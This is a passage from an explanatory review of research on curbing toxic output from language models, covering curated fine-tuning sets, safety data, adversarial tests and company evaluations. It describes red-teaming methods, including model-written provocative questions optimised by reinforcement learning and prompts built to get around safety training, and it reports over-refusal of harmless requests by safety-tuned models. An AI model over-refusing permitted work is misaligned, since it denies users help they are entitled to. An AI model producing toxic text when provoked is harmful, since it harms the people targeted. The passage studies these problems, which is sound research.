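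These ratings measure agreement with the chosen positions, not toxicity. A polite answer that recommended a useless cancer treatment would get a low rating. Solaiman and Dennison also scored the answers with Perspective, averaging its scores for toxicity, severe toxicity, threats and insults. At every model size, the fine-tuned models had lower average scores than the originals. The largest model had the highest score of all before fine-tuning and the lowest of all afterwards.

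One pair of answers shows how fine-tuning could reduce toxicity. Asked why Muslims are terrorists, the original model accepted the premise and described Islam as a religion of hatred. The fine-tuned model replied that the vast majority of Muslims have nothing to do with terrorism and that terrorists take passages of the Qur'an out of context. The fine-tuned model still gave some poor answers. When a child described abuse by a teacher, it told the child they could choose between keeping the abuse secret and telling someone, and that they should be grateful to have that choice.

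### Was it the values or the format?

Fine-tuning on any well-written text might have improved the models' output, so Solaiman and Dennison also fine-tuned models on 100 passages from books and Wikipedia, each about as long as the answers used to train the PALMS models. These control models were less toxic than the original models but more toxic than the PALMS models. They conclude that good writing helps but that the content of the 80 training answers matters more.

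However, the control passages also differed from the PALMS dataset in format. They were ordinary prose, while the PALMS examples and all the test prompts were questions. A base model often treats a question as the start of a web page and continues it with a rant or a story. Training on any 80 sensible answers might prevent much of that. A stronger control would have been the 70 answers on broad subjects without the 10 on sensitive topics, or a set of answers to questions about gardening.

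The format may also help explain why PALMS worked best on the largest models, while Wang and colleagues found large models harder to change. Eighty answers can show a capable model which of its existing ways of writing to use, and GPT-3 had presumably read plenty of calm, factual answers during pre-training. Solaiman and Dennison suggest something similar. Clean documents provide no comparable example of how to respond to a provocation. The studies also measured toxicity differently. PALMS averaged the scores of three answers to each question, while Wang and colleagues used the worst of 25 continuations, often after a hostile opening.

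The learning rate, which controls the size of each adjustment to the parameters, was ten times lower for the largest GPT-3 model than for the smallest, so faster training does not explain the stronger effect on large models.

### How far the effect extends

Solaiman and Dennison report that 34 of the 40 test questions had no similar question in the training set. Their example of a similar pair is a training question about becoming more likeable and a test question about getting classmates to like you. Good ratings on the 34 questions with no similar training question suggest that the model learned more than a set of prepared answers.

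Solaiman and Dennison chose the topics, wrote the positions, and wrote both the training and test questions. The test questions are new, but they are short and direct, like the ones the two researchers had in mind when they designed the dataset. Questions from outsiders would have been a harder test. Solaiman and Dennison also reported no attempts to elicit harmful output from the fine-tuned models with adversarial prompts, and no results on RealToxicityPrompts.

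They also used another format to look for biased associations. They gave the models openings such as "People would describe her as", sampled 800 continuations of each, and found the most common descriptive word. The fine-tuned models' words were generally more neutral, but the smallest of these models still associated Muslims with terrorism, and two associated white people with racial supremacy. The most common word is a crude measure because it ignores everything else the model wrote.

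Fine-tuning hardly affected the largest model's scores on 18 tests of general ability. Eleven scores changed by less than one percentage point (the paper counts 12), and the largest drop was from 78.6% to 76.6%, on adding six-digit numbers. But 13 of the tests were arithmetic, so they are weak evidence of whether the model became worse at fiction, humour or informal conversation. The instructions for the writer of the curated data banned contractions, colloquialisms, anecdotes and the first person, which could plausibly make a model's writing stiffer.

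### Whose values?

Two researchers at one company decided what counted as a good answer. They based their positions on American law and international human rights law, and they acknowledge that this choice and the industry's priorities both reflect powerful institutions. A position can also be contentious without being toxic. For example, they oppose non-conventional medicine as a scientific alternative to medical treatment, a position that many people inside and outside the United States would dispute.

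Solaiman and Dennison reply that their positions are an illustration, not a universal standard. Writing a dataset of 80 answers takes little work, so other communities could write their own, whereas they could not pre-train a model. They add that choosing positions for a large group can marginalise minorities within it, so affected communities should take part. On the injustice topic, they also argue that having no position is still a position, which is fair, since a model's output expresses attitudes even without this fine-tuning.

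Johnson, Panai and colleagues (2022), in *The Ghost in the Machine has an American accent*, give a reason to doubt that cheap datasets are enough. More than 93% of GPT-3's training text was in English. When they gave GPT-3 texts that expressed values from several countries, the output sometimes shifted towards values dominant in the United States. They argue for value pluralism, the view that conflicting values can be legitimate, but they don't consider every position equally reasonable.

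Their finding matters for PALMS because its 80 examples probably work by drawing on similar text from pre-training. Solaiman and Dennison concede that the process may struggle with cultures that are rare in that text, and they did not test this by writing a second dataset with different values. Writing 80 examples takes little work, but it isn't clear that the same number would work equally well for, say, a Bengali-speaking community.

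### Safety examples among ordinary instructions

By 2023, developers were fine-tuning models on datasets of tens of thousands of instructions and answers to make them useful as assistants. Many of these datasets contained little about safety. In *Safety-Tuned LLaMAs*, Bianchi, Suzgun and colleagues (2023) tested one such model, a 7-billion-parameter version of Meta's LLaMA, on instructions for things like breaking the law or discriminating against gay people. Of the first 50 responses they read, 44 were unsafe.

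As a remedy, Bianchi and colleagues mixed safety examples into the same training data. They took 2,000 questions that people had written to provoke harmful answers from an earlier model, turned them into instructions, and had OpenAI's GPT-3.5 write safe responses, most of which were refusals. After checking the responses by hand, they added between 100 and 2,000 of these examples to 20,000 ordinary instructions.

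Harmfulness scores fell with as few as 100 safety examples, and 500 to 1,000 (2.4% to 4.8% of the combined dataset) were enough to lower them substantially. The pattern was similar for a 13-billion-parameter LLaMA and for Falcon 7B. General ability barely changed. With all 2,000 safety examples, accuracy on BoolQ, a test of yes-or-no questions, was 77.09%, compared with 77.16% without any.

These results concern harmful requests in general, but the tests included 178 instructions based on a collection of hate speech, many of which asked the model to justify a prejudice. Even models without safety training usually answered no when asked whether they agreed with a hateful claim, but they often wrote an argument for the same claim when told to. A model's answers to such questions are therefore a poor guide to what it will write on request.

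The wording of the training examples also mattered. Models trained on safe responses to questions, such as how to break into a house, still complied fairly often when instructed to write a guide to doing so. Training on instructions, or on an equal mixture of instructions and questions, worked better. PALMS used only questions for both training and testing, so its results may not hold for instructions.

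Both automatic graders in this study had some connection to the training data. One was trained on ratings from the same collection of provocative questions, and the other was a moderation service from OpenAI, whose model had written the safe responses. However, two of the researchers also found the safety-trained models safer in a blind comparison of 50 responses to malicious instructions, so the result is probably not due to the choice of graders alone.

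### Over-refusal

Too many refusals in the training data make a model refuse harmless requests. Bianchi and colleagues checked for this with 50 safe prompts from an early version of XSTest, a test suite for this problem. The prompts are worded like unsafe ones, for example asking where to shoot a photo or how to kill weeds. The model trained with 2,000 safety examples gave an over-cautious response to more than half of the prompts.

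A calculation with invented figures shows why the number of safety examples matters. In this example, the word "kill" appears in 10 of the 20,000 ordinary instructions and in 2% of the safety examples. With 100 safety examples, 2 of the 12 instructions containing "kill" are paired with a refusal. With 500, it is 10 out of 20, and with 2,000, it is 40 out of 50. In the last case, a model that relied on the word alone would be likely to refuse even harmless requests containing "kill".

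A model may also start refusing ordinary questions about minorities, such as Muslims or gay people, if most of the training examples that mention them are hateful requests followed by refusals. This would resemble the harm from blocklists and biased classifiers, although it would come from the model's refusals and not from text missing from the training data.

Bianchi and colleagues think the model refused harmless requests partly because it was trained on too few harmless examples with alarming wording. Adding answers to questions about weeds and photographs would weaken the link between single words and refusals. In the invented example, adding 30 harmless instructions containing "kill" would cut the share of refusals from 80% to 50%. A curated dataset therefore needs requests the model should answer as well as requests it should refuse.

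PALMS avoids some of the danger of over-refusal because its examples answer sensitive questions instead of declining them. However, Solaiman and Dennison didn't measure over-refusal, and XSTest, a test for it, didn't exist yet.

### How many examples are enough?

The number of examples needed for fine-tuning depends on what they are supposed to change. Solaiman and Dennison estimated a minimum of about 60 for the largest GPT-3 model, based on small experiments that measured punctuation, whether the model answered the question, and whether its answers were the right length. Sixty examples were enough for the model to pick up the format, but the experiments did not measure how many it would need to adopt the positions in the examples or become less toxic.

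The two researchers also suggest that as models grow exponentially, the number of examples needed should fall linearly. They inferred this from the stronger effect in larger models, but did not test it by varying the size of the dataset. Bianchi and colleagues did vary the size, and found that it took hundreds of examples to change how a 7-billion-parameter model responded to malicious instructions, but they didn't investigate whether larger models need fewer. Wang and colleagues tried to reduce toxic continuations of web text, and found that even 50,000 documents had a limited effect on their largest model. Doubling the number helped only slightly.

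A small dataset can teach a model how to answer a recognisable type of request. Making insults less likely in every kind of text is a much broader change, and the published results give no reason to think that 80 examples would be enough.

The quality of the curated examples can matter as much as their number. In an early attempt at PALMS, one of the researchers wrote the answers herself. Her answers were poor, and the model's answers were similarly poor and seemed more biased, so she and her colleague hired a professional. They did not investigate this informal observation further, but with 80 examples, each one makes up more than 1% of the dataset, so a careless answer has a lot of influence.

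### Letting models write the examples

In *Cleansing the Artificial Mind*, Zhang, Jiang and Zou (2026) tried to remove the human writer by having models find and correct their own toxic text. Each model first generated text freely, reviewed it, and listed words and phrases that tended to signal toxicity. It then generated more text. Whenever a listed expression appeared, the model classified the sentence as toxic or not and, if it was toxic, rewrote it. The software saved each toxic sentence and its rewrite as a pair.

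The researchers then trained the model on these pairs with DPO, the preference training that Li and colleagues also used. For a prompt x with a clean continuation y⁺ and a toxic one y⁻, the loss is:

L = −log σ( β log [πθ(y⁺|x) / π₀(y⁺|x)] − β log [πθ(y⁻|x) / π₀(y⁻|x)] )

Here π₀ is the model before this training, πθ is the model during it, σ maps any number to a value between 0 and 1, and β controls how strongly the loss depends on changes from the original model. The loss falls if the clean version gains probability relative to the toxic version, y⁻. The loss for fine-tuning on clean text has no term for y⁻, so that method reduces the probability of toxic wording only indirectly.

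Zhang and colleagues tested four models that had already been through ordinary post-training. They compared the self-written pairs with ParaDetox, a human-curated dataset, and DetoxLLM, a dataset of ChatGPT text. The table shows the share of responses that Perspective scored as toxic when the prompts came from ToxiGen, the set of statements about minorities.

| Model | No further training | ParaDetox | DetoxLLM | Self-written pairs |
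|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 39.5% | 27.8% | 25.3% | 20.0% |
| Llama 3 8B | 38.3% | 30.1% | 28.0% | 21.5% |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 33.7% | 16.3% | 17.2% | 8.0% |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 37.1% | 33.6% | 30.7% | 13.7% |

The self-written pairs did best for every model, but they had an advantage because Zhang and colleagues built them from 20,000 ToxiGen samples and tested the models on another 4,000, while the two rival datasets came from other sources. In a fairer comparison, they gave an older automatic method, CMD, the same 6,000 prompts, and the self-written pairs still did better, but by a much smaller margin. The share of toxic responses from Llama 3.2 3B fell from 26.8% to 14.4% with CMD and to 11.4% with the self-written pairs.

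Before this training, Llama 3.1 8B already identified all the toxic ToxiGen statements and wrongly flagged only 1.1% of the harmless ones, yet it produced toxic text in response to 39.5% of the prompts. At least for this model, an inability to recognise toxicity does not explain the toxic output.

Toxic text written by language models can be a poor substitute for human abuse when training a tool to rewrite toxic sentences politely. In *‹think› So let's replace this phrase with insult... ‹/think›*, Pletenev, Moskovskiy and Panchenko (2025) found that tools trained on machine-written toxic sentences did up to 30% worse than those trained on human ones, because the language models kept using the same few insults. This lack of variety matters a great deal for a tool that has to handle whatever people write. It may matter less for reducing a model's own toxic output, because the training needs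 to suppress the insults that the model tends to use. However, human abuse in a prompt could still lead the model to use toxic language that its own training pairs didn't cover.

*UniDetox* (2025) compresses a large dataset instead of writing a new one. It uses dataset distillation, which aims to produce a small artificial dataset with much the same training effect as a large one.

### Curated sets in current post-training

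PALMS treated a small dataset as a complete remedy for a base model. Post-training now usually involves training on a large set of example answers and then on preferences, so a small curated set is at most one component. InstructGPT, an early OpenAI model trained this way, learned from human demonstrations and human rankings of its answers. Wang and colleagues report that it produced 25% fewer toxic outputs than GPT-3 when instructed to be respectful. Their own fine-tuning lowered toxicity probability by 27% in their largest model. The figures come from different models and tests, but they suggest that preference training did not immediately make the older approach obsolete.

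It is hard to say how much companies rely on small curated sets today. Bianchi and colleagues had to build their own safety data partly because the datasets used for ChatGPT and Llama 2 were not public. When a developer uses a separate safety model, as Beam's developer did, it is even harder to trace the effect of any one set of examples.

A small curated set is most likely to be useful for correcting a specific weakness, such as bad answers about one minority or refusals of harmless questions, in a model that already follows instructions. PALMS did this in its second round by adding questions on weak topics. The ParaDetox results suggest there is still room for such corrections, since human-curated pairs lowered the share of toxic responses from post-trained models by between 3.5 and 17.4 percentage points. None of these experiments shows what 80 carefully written answers would add to a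 model that has already had extensive preference training. A developer could test this with little compute by fine-tuning one copy of such a model on the answers and another on 80 neutral questions and answers, then comparing both on RealToxicityPrompts and XSTest.

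## Do treated models still produce toxic text under adversarial prompts?

Models treated with either defence still produce some toxic text in response to ordinary prompts, and often more in response to adversarial ones. An adversarial prompt is one chosen or constructed to make a model produce output its developers trained it to avoid. Researchers have tested models with ordinary web text and with prompts written by people, written by another language model, or found by automated search. The failure rates range from 0.2% to 82%, but the tests define failure differently, and few compare a treated model with an untreated copy of itself. The tests are therefore good evidence that toxic output persists, but much weaker evidence of how much each defence reduces it.

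### Ordinary text that provokes toxicity

The prompts in RealToxicityPrompts are half-sentences from web pages that were not written to attack language models. Gehman and colleagues tested them on five untreated models and on treated versions of GPT-2, including one trained further on clean documents. For 1,225 prompts, every untreated model produced at least one continuation that Perspective scored at 0.9 or more for toxicity. For 327 of those prompts, about 27%, every treated model did too.

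The count of 327 probably leaves out PPLM, the slow steering method that gave the lowest scores, because Gehman and colleagues ran it on only 10,000 prompts. If they chose these at random, the sample would include only about 120 of the 1,225 prompts, far fewer than 327.

A score of 0.9 from every model is also a strict standard. At the usual threshold of 0.5, the version of GPT-2 trained on clean documents produced at least one toxic continuation for about 31% of all prompts. At least a tenth of the 1,225 prompts came from unreliable news sites or from pages shared on forums that Reddit had banned or quarantined.

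The prompts in RealToxicityPrompts have less effect on newer models. *Prompt-Counterfactual Explanations for Generative AI System Behavior* (2026), which gives examples from Llama and OLMo models, describes the vast majority of the prompts as unlikely to lead to toxic responses from current models. Toxic responses still occurred, but rarely. A good result on RealToxicityPrompts is therefore weaker evidence of safety than it was in 2020.

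Mendu and colleagues made a harder test, HAVOC, with 10,376 openings taken from web pages that contained or discussed any of the five kinds of harm in their survey of training data. They used a language model to cut each passage at the point where the rest was most likely to turn toxic. They tested six base models from the Gemma 2, Llama 3.2 and Mistral families, with 1 billion to 27 billion parameters. Each model wrote one 200-token continuation per opening, choosing the most likely token at every step.

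On average across the six models, 27% of the results were toxic, with rates of 76% for toxic openings and 12% for the others. These figures imply that about a quarter of the openings were toxic, so the overall rate depends heavily on the mix that Mendu and colleagues chose. For hate and violence alone, the rate was 65% after toxic openings and 1% after safe ones.

The 76% may overstate how often the models themselves wrote toxic text. GPT-4o labelled the opening and continuation together, so a toxic opening with a harmless continuation could still count as a failure. The figure for openings that were not toxic is more informative, because the continuation must have introduced the harm there.

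Mendu and colleagues found fairly similar rates of toxic output for all six models and published only the averages. They tested base models, so the HAVOC results show how much toxicity post-training has to reduce, but not how well it does so.

### Longer openings in 17 languages

*PolygloToxicityPrompts* (Jain, Kumar and colleagues, 2024) tested 62 models, including some that had been through post-training. The full dataset has 425,000 prompts in 17 languages, scored with Perspective. Each prompt is the first half of a web document and averages about 400 tokens, compared with 12 in RealToxicityPrompts. For the tests, each model generated ten continuations of up to 512 tokens per prompt on a smaller set of 5,000 prompts per language.

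One of the models Jain and colleagues tested was GPT-3.5 Turbo, which OpenAI had trained on human preferences. They switched off the separate safety settings of the service they used, so the results reflect the model more than any filters around it. The table groups the languages by how much text is available in them.

| Text available in the language | Average toxicity score | Openings with at least one toxic continuation in ten |
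|---|---|---|
| Most | 0.197 | 26.4% |
| Medium | 0.207 | 28.7% |
| Least | 0.216 | 27.1% |

These percentages imply that at least 3% of individual continuations were toxic, according to the formula for repeated sampling. The average score rises slightly as text becomes scarcer, but the share of openings with a toxic continuation does not follow the same order, so the pattern is weak for this model. The pattern was clearer for most of the BLOOMZ models, another multilingual family.

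Differences between individual languages were larger. The three kinds of multilingual model that Jain and colleagues compared scored lowest for toxicity in Russian and Dutch, and wrote highly toxic continuations in Hindi and Czech. The researchers suspect that the models had too little training text and safety training in Hindi. For nine languages, including Czech and Dutch, the researchers had found too little toxic text and added machine translations. Translation alone can't explain the high scores in Czech, since the Dutch openings also included translations.

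Post-trained models were less toxic than base models. Base models had an average toxicity score of 0.281, and models fine-tuned on instructions scored 0.4 standard deviations lower. The difference is moderate, and the two groups' scores overlap a great deal. Models with preference training scored only slightly lower than those with instruction fine-tuning alone. The groups contain different models, so some of the gap may come from differences in pre-training.

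Post-training also weakened the correlation between the toxicity of a prompt and the toxicity of its continuation, from 0.65 for base models to 0.44 for models fine-tuned on instructions and 0.49 for models with preference training. Among the most toxic prompts, the correlation was below 0.2 for both groups of post-trained models. These models were therefore much less likely than base models to match the tone of an abusive prompt, though some of their continuations were still highly toxic.

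The method of preference training made little difference to toxicity. Jain and colleagues compared models trained on the same data with DPO and three other methods, and found that average toxicity differed by less than 0.1 standard deviations. They conclude that the choice of preference data may matter more than the method.

Two versions of Google's Gemma 7B were trained on English preference data, one on human judgements and the other on AI judgements. The version trained on AI judgements was less toxic in English, while the version trained on human judgements was less toxic in the other languages. The versions also differed in training method, so this is only weak evidence that a curated English dataset might protect users of other languages less well.

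Toxicity also depended on model size, at least before post-training. Among the Pythia models, which were all trained on the same data, toxicity rose with size up to about 2.8 billion parameters and then levelled off. Models with a billion parameters or more were clearly more toxic than the smallest, which has 70 million. Results from very small models, such as Korbak and colleagues' experiment with 124 million parameters, may therefore not hold for larger ones. Jain and colleagues found no consistent effect of size among models with safety training.

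### Prompts written by people

In 2016, Microsoft withdrew its chatbot Tay after users provoked it into sending racist and sexual tweets to more than 50,000 followers. *Red Teaming Language Models with Language Models* (Perez, Huang and colleagues, 2022) uses the case to illustrate how developers can prepare for many kinds of abuse and still overlook one that users find.

Luong, Le and colleagues (2024), in *Realistic Evaluation of Toxicity in Large Language Models*, built the Thoroughly Engineered Toxicity (TET) test from messages that people had sent to chatbots. They searched more than a million conversations with 25 language models on public websites, and an automatic detector of hateful language flagged the replies to 6,571 opening messages. They then gave these messages to five open models, scored the replies with Perspective, and kept the 2,546 messages that led to the highest scores.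 Some are ordinary requests, and others use elaborate instructions that people had devised to get around safety training.

Luong and colleagues compared TET with prompts based on ToxiGen, a set of statements about minority groups. They chose ToxiGen prompts that were about as toxic as those in TET. The table shows average Perspective scores on a scale of 0 to 100.

| Model | TET | ToxiGen prompts |
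|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 7B Chat | 23.0 | 11.8 |
| ChatGPT 3.5 | 24.4 | 5.3 |
| Orca 2 7B | 41.8 | 8.3 |
| Zephyr 7B | 53.9 | 18.5 |

All four models scored much higher on TET, so offensive wording alone does not explain why the prompts worked. The scores are averages, so they don't measure how many replies were toxic. An average of 24 could mean that a quarter of the replies were extremely toxic and the rest harmless, or that most were mildly rude.

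Luong and colleagues used five models to pick the prompts, including Llama 2 7B Chat, Orca 2 7B and Zephyr, so the selection process exaggerates the difference in the table for those three. ChatGPT was not one of the five, and its score still rose almost fivefold, so the prompts might work on other models too. However, every prompt had already led to a toxic reply from at least one chatbot, and some of those replies may have come from ChatGPT.

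Of the models tested, Llama 2 70B Chat had the lowest average toxicity score, 17.9, and OpenChat 3.5 the highest, 58.5. A low average did not guarantee protection against every kind of attack. On 97 prompts that Luong and colleagues found to follow the same template, ChatGPT scored 58.3 and Orca 2 7B only 25.8, although ChatGPT had the lower score on the full test. A developer who tests a model with only one style of attack could easily misjudge its safety.

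People who want toxic text from a chatbot are not typical users, however. Jain and colleagues tested multilingual models on a translated sample of real chatbot conversations and found lower average toxicity than with their web openings. They suggest that preference training protects models better against what users usually type than against the sort of text on web pages. That would fit the training data, which is mostly requests and answers.

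### Prompts written by another model

Writing test prompts by hand is slow, so Perez and colleagues had a language model write them. They used the prompts to test a chatbot based on DeepMind's 280-billion-parameter Gopher. DeepMind had lightly filtered Gopher's training data with SafeSearch but had not fine-tuned the chatbot, relying only on a written prompt to guide its behaviour.

A second copy of Gopher wrote 500,000 questions that might start a conversation, without being asked for hostile ones. A 1.4-billion-parameter classifier, which considered each reply together with its question, judged 18,444 of the chatbot's replies (3.7%) offensive. Only 2.3% of the questions were offensive, so some of the offensive replies followed inoffensive questions.

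Perez and colleagues then used the successful questions to guide the question-writing model towards similar ones. Their most effective method was reinforcement learning, which rewarded the model for questions that led to offensive replies. With the strongest version, more than 40% of replies were offensive. But 78% of the questions contained the same word, so this version was repeatedly exploiting one weakness. The 3.7% is therefore a better guide than the 40% to how often the chatbot failed on varied questions.

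The same classifier provided the reward and scored the results, so reinforcement learning may have favoured questions whose replies were wrongly labelled offensive, which would inflate the 40%. Perez and colleagues acknowledge that a flawed classifier can produce many false alarms, and recommend checking its results with other classifiers or with people. Their classifier also measured offensiveness in a conversation, so its rates are not directly comparable with Perspective scores. They had found Perspective inaccurate for this purpose because it did not use the conversation as context.

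The researchers compared the model's questions with 2,598 that people had written to provoke a chatbot. With a milder version of reinforcement learning, the model's questions were about as varied as the human ones and about as likely to lead to an offensive reply. However, 36% of the human questions were themselves offensive, compared with at most 19% of the model's. People and models evidently find different weaknesses, so a test that used questions from only one of them would miss some failures.

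Perez and colleagues also let the question-writing model hold whole conversations with the chatbot. After one offensive reply, the chatbot was more likely to give others. Tests that score only the first answer will miss this effect, and Luong and colleagues used only the first message of each conversation.

Automated tests can also help improve data filters. Some of the chatbot's offensive replies repeated discriminatory jokes from its training data, and Perez and colleagues suggest using such cases to find documents to remove. But these tests can only expose text that the model reproduces, so they can't replace checking the training data itself.

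### Prompts found by automated search

An automated search can use a model's parameters to look for adversarial prompts, which need not read like normal language. This requires full access to the model, so it mainly threatens models that anyone can download. Li and colleagues used such a search to test whether training on toxic text had made their models harder to attack. They ran it on 200 harmful requests against models with about a billion parameters and measured how often the attacks succeeded.

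| Training text | No steering | Strong steering |
|---|---|---|
| Clean text only | 80% | 46% |
| 10% 4chan posts | 82% | 38.5% |

Without steering, the two models were about equally vulnerable, so keeping 4chan posts out of the training data gave no visible protection against this attack. That is not very surprising, because the requests covered harmful subjects in general and the attack success rate does not measure toxic language. Neither model had been post-trained, so neither had learned to refuse anything. Li and colleagues do not report how often the models completed the same requests without an attack, so it is hard to tell how much the attack contributed.

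Steering lowered the attack success rate by 34 percentage points for the clean model and 43.5 for the other. With 200 requests, differences this large are very unlikely to be due to chance.

The gap between the two steered models is less certain. If p₁ and p₂ are the two success rates and n is the number of requests, the standard error of the difference is:

SE = √[p₁(1 − p₁)/n + p₂(1 − p₂)/n]

The standard error of the difference between rates of 0.46 and 0.385, with 200 requests per model, is about 0.049, so the gap of 0.075 is about 1.5 standard errors. If the two models were equally vulnerable, a gap at least this large would appear about 13% of the time. Li and colleagues would have needed about 330 requests per model for the same gap to be statistically significant at the usual 5% level. A request-by-request comparison might have been more sensitive, but the paper gives only the totals.

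The calculation also leaves out differences between training runs, which could easily amount to a few points. Strong steering raised the loss on ordinary text more for the model whose training data included 4chan posts, so that model may have completed fewer harmful requests partly because it had become worse at writing coherent text. This test alone is too small to support Li and colleagues' conclusion that toxic training data can make a model more resistant to attacks.

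### When later training weakens the treatment

A model can also become more toxic without any attack if developers train it further for another purpose. Kini, Reddy and colleagues (2026), in *Does Reasoning Preserve Alignment?*, studied this in reasoning models, which write out intermediate steps before answering. They compared open reasoning models of 1.5 billion to 14 billion parameters with the ordinary assistants that developers had started from. They used 1,200 toxic prompts from RealToxicityPrompts and scored only the final answers.

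The table shows expected toxicity, a measure based on Perspective scores, on a scale from 0 to 100. Each model received either a neutral instruction or an instruction to avoid toxic content.

| Models | Neutral instruction | Instruction to avoid toxicity |
|---|---|---|
| Original assistants | 17.7 | 13.5 |
| Fine-tuned on examples of reasoning | 41.9 | 40.9 |
| Trained by reinforcement learning | 31.4 | 20.9 |
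| Trained to imitate a stronger reasoning model | 20.3 | 13.8 |

Fine-tuning on examples of reasoning, which were not meant to teach toxic language, more than doubled the score. An instruction to avoid toxicity then had almost no effect. Maini and colleagues saw a similar loss of safety after they fine-tuned models on school mathematics, so further fine-tuning can weaken the protection from earlier fine-tuning even when nobody intends it to.

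But the fine-tuned models had also got worse in other ways. In a test about events of 2023, they refused 74% of the questions and answered almost none correctly. Some of the increase in toxicity may therefore come from general damage to the models, which more careful fine-tuning might avoid. The models trained to imitate a stronger one stayed close to the original assistants in toxicity, so training for reasoning does not have to make a model much more toxic.

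Kini and colleagues suggest that the models became less safe because their behaviour had drifted a long way from that of the original assistants. They measured the drift with the Kullback–Leibler divergence. If Q(y|x) is the original model's probability of response y to prompt x, and P(y|x) is the new model's, then:

D(P‖Q) = average of log [P(y|x) / Q(y|x)] over responses y sampled from P

On toxic prompts with a neutral instruction, the divergence was 474 for a fine-tuned model with 1.5 billion parameters, 346 for one trained by reinforcement learning, and 357 for one trained by imitation. The fine-tuned model changed most, as the explanation predicts. But the imitation model changed slightly more than the reinforcement-learning model, even though imitation models were much less toxic on average. The amount of change is therefore at most a useful warning sign, and developers would still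 have to test for toxicity directly.

Kini and colleagues lacked the resources to test models with 70 billion parameters, and companies may do more than these developers did to preserve safety training. The results are a reason to repeat toxicity tests after every major stage of training.

### Company tests in 2025 and 2026

Companies' own tests of recent commercial models give the lowest failure rates. Anthropic regularly tests its Claude models on requests that break its usage policy and reports the share of harmless responses. The failure rates in the table are 100% minus that share. The figure for Claude Opus 4.1 comes from Anthropic's *Claude 4.1 System Card*. The others come from secondary accounts of later system cards: *Claude Opus 4.5 Model Card, Alignment and Safety* (a commentary posted on the website LessWrong) and *Section 8* (an unofficial summary of the Claude Mythos Preview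 card).

| Model | Requests without a harmless response |
|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.1 | 1.24% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 0.22% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | About 0.8% |
| Claude Mythos Preview | 2.16% |

The rates do not form a clear trend, because Anthropic has changed the test over time. It added new subjects for Claude Opus 4.1, and for Claude Mythos Preview it added a category on illegal drugs and reorganised several others. The LessWrong commentary describes the test as saturated, meaning that scores are so close to 100% that they hardly distinguish between models. The commentary focuses more on refusals of harmless requests on sensitive subjects, which rose from 0.13% for Claude Opus 4.1 to 0.23% for Claude Opus 4.5.

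These rates combine all areas of Anthropic's policy, so they do not show how often the models wrote hateful or harassing text. Harmlessness is also a different standard from non-toxicity. Jain and colleagues found a correlation of 0.78 between the scores of Perspective and Llama Guard, which detects unsafe content. Perspective was better at detecting explicit abuse, while Llama Guard identified some subtly unsafe answers. A model could therefore do well in a safety test and still produce rude text, or write politely about something dangerous.

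The tests also use single requests, whereas a determined user can try again. If each attempt had a 1.24% chance of success, a user who made 25 attempts would have a 27% chance of succeeding at least once. The real figure is probably lower, because a model's failures tend to cluster on certain requests. But users can also reword a request or build up to it over a conversation. Anthropic reports that Claude Opus 5, released in July 2026, has a high rate of harmless responses to single requests and behaves similarly to the earlier Claude Opus 4.8 in longer conversations.

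OpenAI's *Safety overview GPT-6 Astra* reports that GPT-6 Astra responded more safely than GPT-5.6 Sol to difficult requests, some from real use and others from people trying to make the model fail. It also refused fewer harmless requests. This is the company's own assessment, and an improvement over an earlier model does not mean that the remaining failures are rare.

OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) warns, in discussing its alignment tests, that an absence of observed failures does not establish that a model is reliable in other settings. The same is true of toxicity tests. If a model passed 1,000 independent tests without a failure, its true failure rate could still be as high as 0.3%, using the standard 95% upper limit of about 3/n for n tests. Over ten million similar requests, that could mean up to 30,000 failures.

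No result for these commercial models isolates the effect of data filtering or of fine-tuning on curated data, because the companies combine many defences. Anthropic found that Claude Opus 5 handled harmful requests better on Anthropic's website, where the model also receives written safety instructions, than when outside developers used it without them. The same trained model can therefore fail at different rates depending on how it is deployed. Data filtering may have contributed to the low failure rates, but extensive post-training could have produced similar rates without filtering.

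## Why does toxicity survive both defences?

The toxicity that remains after data filtering or fine-tuning has four main explanations. All four could be true, but each predicts something different.

| Explanation | What we would expect if it is right |
|---|---|
| Filters miss some toxic text | As filters miss less, toxicity falls towards zero, even after hostile prompts |
| The prompt supplies what the training data lacked | A model trained on entirely clean text is polite on its own but still continues hostile text in kind |
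| Fine-tuning suppresses toxicity without removing it | Small internal changes or further training on harmless text bring toxicity back |
| A long enough prompt can amplify any toxic tendency that remains | Toxicity keeps rising as a hostile prompt gets longer, however rare it was at first |

### Toxic text that the filter misses

Every filter lets some toxic documents through, and HarmFormer missed more than half of the pages that promoted hate or violence. Classifiers of rude language are especially likely to miss harmful text with a neutral tone. In *Fine-tuning Aligned Language Models Compromises Safety*, Qi, Zeng and colleagues (2023) ran three moderation tools on 100 answers to harmful requests, all of which GPT-4 had given the maximum harm rating. Perspective flagged only 17 of the answers, OpenAI's moderation service 21, and Detoxify 27.

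However, missed documents may not be the whole explanation. Welbl and colleagues' mildest filter removed every C4 document that Perspective scored above 0.2, which left none that met the usual standard for toxicity (0.5 or more). The resulting model still produced at least one toxic continuation for 63% of toxic prompts. Either Perspective had failed to detect toxic passages, perhaps deep inside long documents, or the model had learned to write toxic text from non-toxic documents.

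Stricter filters reduced toxicity further, although the extra documents they removed all scored 0.2 or less. Those documents could contain overlooked abuse, or merely irritable language that helps a model write insults. Training a model only on text that people had checked would distinguish between these explanations, but checking billions of words would be extremely expensive.

### What the prompt supplies

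A model can build an insult from ordinary words, as the example of "vermin" showed, and a filter that removed every document containing such words would leave hardly any text. When a prompt is the start of a furious message to a colleague, the hostile context is already there and the model only has to add the words.

The published results roughly show how much a hostile prompt raises the chance of toxic output. The next table uses the formula for 25 samples to convert toxicity probabilities from Welbl and colleagues and from Gehman and colleagues into the chance that a single continuation is toxic.

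| Model | No prompt | Toxic prompts | Increase |
|---|---|---|---|
| Welbl and colleagues, no filter | 0.7% | 7.8% | 11 times |
| Welbl and colleagues, strictest filter | 0.16% | 2.1% | 13 times |
| GPT-2, untreated | 1.6% | 8.1% | 5 times |
| GPT-2, trained further on clean documents | 0.4% | 3.5% | 9 times |

Filtering lowered both rates by a factor of about four, so the filtered model was less toxic overall, but a toxic prompt still raised its rate by roughly the same factor. For GPT-2, a toxic prompt had a larger relative effect after further training on clean documents, probably because those documents contain few hostile openings.

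These figures are approximate because the formula understates the rates after toxic prompts and a rate of 0.16% may be mostly false alarms from the classifier.

Post-training can weaken a model's tendency to match a prompt's tone, as Jain and colleagues' comparison with base models suggests, but it doesn't remove the model's toxic vocabulary.

### What preference training changes inside a model

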